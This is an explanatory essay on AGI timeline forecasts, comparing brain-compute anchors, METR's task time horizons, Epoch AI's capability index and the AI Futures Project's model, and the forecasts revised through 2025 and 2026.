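Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated computing power as the endpoint of his forecast. In a 1998 essay he estimated, from programs for robot vision, that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at about 100 trillion instructions per second. The price of computing had been falling for decades, and he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had set a target ten times lower and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2030. Computers improved fast enough between the two forecasts to make up for the higher target.

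In a 1999 book, Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 20 quadrillion calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020, and the software to catch up by 2029.

Kurzweil's hardware target was 200 times higher than Moravec's, yet their dates for reaching those targets were close together. If the price of computing halves every year, a 200-fold difference in the target moves the date by less than eight years. When growth continues at a constant percentage, the forecast date is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the target.

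Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Kurzweil's forecast was too early, since the best cards at around $1,000 in 2020 were several hundred times too slow. But the 2022 card did not provide human-level intelligence. Training a network takes far more computation than running it, and the same card would have needed about 120 years to do the arithmetic that went into training GPT-3.

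### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report usually called "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative AI is one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra gave six estimates of the computation required, each based on a fact about biology. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three others were for a neural network about as large as the brain, trained roughly as engineers train networks now. They differed in the length of the task the network had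 to practise. The last was based on the size of the human genome. Cotra gave the three neural network estimates a combined weight of 65%, the genome 10%, evolution 10% and a single lifetime 5%. The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

She then estimated when a company could afford that much computing. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it approached 1% of the economy. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. From these estimates, she put the chance of transformative AI by about 2050 at 50%.

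A simplified version shows which numbers most affect the date. Suppose that the largest training run of 2020 was a trillion times too small, which is about 40 doublings. Cheaper hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, for a total of 1.3, so the gap closes after 31 years, in 2051. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the gap grows by 3.3 doublings and closes two and a half years later. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the computation that language models needed about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms contribute 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.4, and the date becomes 2037.

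Scott Alexander came to the same conclusion in a 2026 assessment on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks nearly everything in Cotra's report was more or less right except its estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress, which was much too low. Cotra had taken the estimate from the only study of the subject that existed and, as she said herself, rounded it down. Alexander thinks her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded it up.

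One less charitable reader suggested in the comments that social pressure had settled the answer in advance, and that with a higher figure for algorithms Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The reader pointed to her 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040. Cotra had made about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, and attributed them mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that the details had made him believe the reader's theory less. The update shows that a careful person could get dates ten years apart from the same model largely without new facts, though it doesn't establish a motive.

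Yudkowsky had criticized the method in 2021, calling it a trick that never works, because the brain's computation tells us little about what a machine built on other principles would need. A tenfold error in the target hardly matters, as the example shows, but Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take more than 40 years to cover at her growth rates. If biology is irrelevant, the error could be that large.

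### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can avoid guessing about brains by measuring what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon does this for software tasks, using the time they take people as the scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

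A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the length of time a system can work unsupervised. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

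GPT-3.5's horizon was about 30 seconds, according to Understanding AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The preview of Mythos reached about 16 hours in May, the longest horizon METR trusted its set of tasks to measure.

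Extrapolating from o3 with a doubling every seven months would have given a time horizon of about six and a half hours by May 2026. The actual horizon was about two and a half times as long, because the trend had sped up. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already reported this acceleration, putting the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth of about ten times a year in early 2026, compared with three times a year before 2024. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) so quickly, but still gave a median of three years to AGI.

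The extrapolation itself takes one line. If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a length *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months. With 16 hours in May 2026 as the starting point, and 2,000 hours in a working year, the dates are:

| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year | September 2028 | mid-2030 |
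| Ten working years | late 2029 | spring 2032 |

The calculation does not show which row corresponds to AGI. A METR researcher warns in a note (METR, 2026) that even guessing what a horizon of months or years would mean is fraught. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people.

The starting point is uncertain too. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons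 by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the difficulty of a task for an AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, which supports extrapolating from 16 hours. But some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from models passing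 through the easier range.

METR has since replaced part of the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's new results on 20 November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

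### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests covering different kinds of tasks. Laboratories publish different scores, so Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model that best fit all the known scores. This lets it rate a model that nobody has run on every test. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the end of 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

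An index point has no everyday meaning, so forecasters convert points into doublings of METR's horizon. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the usual rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, and 16.4 points a year is one every three and a half to four months. These rates agree well with METR's trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion was derived from models that appear in both the index and METR's measurements.

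The index is hard to use for a long forecast because nobody knows what score AGI would get. It is better at showing whether progress has sped up or slowed down, which in late 2026 became the main point of dispute about when AGI would arrive.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a successor to the model behind *AI 2027*. They forecast "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and allow for AI systems speeding up the research that produces further improvements. Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

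The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

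In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% horizon he thought it would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by a little over six months at his estimated current doubling time of four months. He had also shortened that estimate from 5.5 months. A one-year horizon is roughly nine doublings from a starting point of about three hours, so in a plain extrapolation the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by more than a year.

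By August the three forecasters preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract one from the factor and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the remainder doubles every six months, after six months they will work at twice their speed without AI, after a year at three times and after 18 months at five times. Uplift is closer to what they are forecasting, but the method depends on engineers correctly judging how much AI speeds them up.

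Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for so long.

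If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

The forecasters responded with several extrapolations of when the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that would lead a company to dismiss all its human researchers, would arrive. Continuing the recent trend in research judgement gave the second half of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI had automated gave late 2027, and engineers' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their model with many settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

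The last result deserves the least weight. The model gave the present less than a 4% chance, so something was wrong with it, and the runs that match the present come from its extreme tail. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The other extrapolations are simpler but not independent, since most rest on Anthropic's data from a single year. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

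The trend also depends on which data go into it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could fairly describe one jump at Mythos and then progress at the usual pace. Adding the unreleased models makes the trend line bend upward and stay steeper. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the rest came from AI.

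### The swings of 2025 and 2026

The record of these two years offers little support for the idea that forecasters who rely on trends change their minds less than people who rely on impressions.

In January 2025, after the first reasoning models, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data centre" in two to three years. By the end of the year the mood had reversed, partly because companies could not keep paying for longer and longer reasoning by their models. 80,000 Hours also attributes the change to research getting harder as it advances, so an AI company may need a lot of automation just to maintain its pace. Adding this effect to the AI Futures Project's model moved its forecasts one to two years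 later.

The mood reversed again in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released strong coding models on the same day, and a Google engineer reported that Claude Code had reproduced in an hour a prototype of something her team had worked on for a year. By the autumn even people inside the companies were revising their forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

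The measurements changed much less than the opinions. Epoch AI's index kept rising on the same trend in 2025, and METR's time horizon grew faster that year than the year before. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was possible, but GPT-5's was little more than two. He was partly disappointed by the year's progress, although it was about 50% faster than the historical rate on METR's measure.

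Forecasts based on measured trends still changed a great deal, because small changes in a growth rate make large changes to a distant date. Kokotajlo's expected wait for an Automated Coder fell about 40% between the start of 2026 and April, from nearly four years to a little over two. Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed AI researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24. Kokotajlo's forecast changed by about the same proportion as the survey's, in a quarter of the time.

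The trend forecasters have two advantages over survey respondents. Their dates have moved in both directions, and they publish the numbers they changed. A reader who thinks a one-year horizon is too low a bar for an Automated Coder can change it back to three years in the calculation and see how the forecast moves, which isn't possible with a survey answer of 2047.

Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions came from people who should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, while Lifland and colleagues, who had read the same report, call it likely. Survey respondents disagreed much more widely.

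### The newest dates

Published dates refer to milestones of very different difficulty:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2026 | A single system that passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and scores highly on set exams and programming problems | Median November 2033 |
| METR researcher, February 2026 | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development | Median late 2032 |
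| Clark of Anthropic, October 2026 | AI could fully take over its own improvement | More likely in 2027 than 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The second row comes from one METR researcher's model, which METR (2026) described in its February progress report as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The researcher deliberately chose conservative assumptions. METR measures the trend but does not issue an official date for AGI.

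Metaculus's volunteers can use trends or ignore them. Its January median also predates the second reversal of opinion, so the six-year gap between the first and last rows partly reflects changes between January and November. Part of the gap also comes from the requirement to assemble a model car, because a system could do all white-collar work without being able to handle physical objects.

### Benchmarks and jobs

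Sceptics have criticised METR's graph almost since it appeared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that the results said little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected in May 2026 that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks are all software. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticised the small and unrepresentative group of people whose completion times set the scale. It also listed ways in which METR itself says its tasks are easier than real ones: a computer can mark them, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and none requires dealing with other people.

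Naam has better evidence, because OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well the AI agents used by their own staff perform on real work. He finds that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The time horizons converted from the capability index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

How much this delays AGI depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at four months per doubling it moves every forecast date back 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, adding a fixed number of months will not correct the forecasts.

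OpenAI's results at lower reliability look more like the benchmark trend. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By autumn they completed 46% and 35%. A rough curve fitted to those percentages gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in autumn, a doubling about every five months. Both results can be right if agents are getting much better at sometimes completing hard tasks but only slightly better at completing easy tasks reliably. OpenAI also warns that as the models improve, employees may give them different work. If employees choose harder tasks, the success rate will understate the improvement.

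Agents' success also depends on the kind of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring the training of models but only 25% of those writing code to run finished models for users. Their average success rate can therefore rise smoothly while they still fail at some essential part of a job.

### When the growth in spending ends

All these trends have risen while companies multiplied their spending on chips, electricity and staff. Companies can't do this for much longer, because they have been drawing those inputs away from the rest of the economy. Wiblin calculates that at current growth rates AI will use a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by 2032. The next step up might be a single model costing $1 trillion or $10 trillion to train. He therefore expects 2028 to 2032 to be decisive, with slower progress afterwards if AGI has not arrived.

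In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, with the faster figure for algorithms, growth in spending supplies 0.5 of the 2.4 doublings a year. Without it, the remaining wait would be about a quarter longer. That probably understates the delay, because companies discover better algorithms partly by running expensive experiments, and cheaper chips depend on investment in factories.

An earlier end is possible if investors lose confidence. Alexander thinks a crash would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company could buy failed rivals' data centres at a discount. A reader answered that nobody would build new chip factories after a crash, so the amount of computing power added each year would stop growing. But companies that can no longer afford larger systems could still make their existing ones far cheaper to use. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per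 puzzle on its record ARC-AGI-1 score, and a year later it matched the score for $11 per puzzle.

### A breakthrough that no curve shows

Hawkins's objection applies to forecasts based on trends as well as to expert forecasts. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had, the curves could keep rising for years without anyone achieving AGI. Continual learning, which language models still lack, is the ability most often suggested as needing such an idea, and Wiblin saw little progress on it in 2025.

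Defenders of trend-based forecasts can reply that the trends already reflect past breakthroughs. METR's curve, which begins in 2019, spans the shifts from scaling up training on text to training on human feedback and then to reasoning. Extrapolating it assumes that new ideas will keep arriving about as often as they have, which is a weaker assumption than that none will be needed. The extrapolation fails if a needed idea is much harder to find than the earlier ones, or if it concerns an ability that the tests don't measure.

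Judgement about what to research may be such an ability. A new benchmark, TasteVal, tests how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, on eight tasks from AI development. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt, and AI's score had been doubling roughly every three months. But the test supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether a system can choose a good one. OpenAI's researchers say people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one who works on the initial training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.
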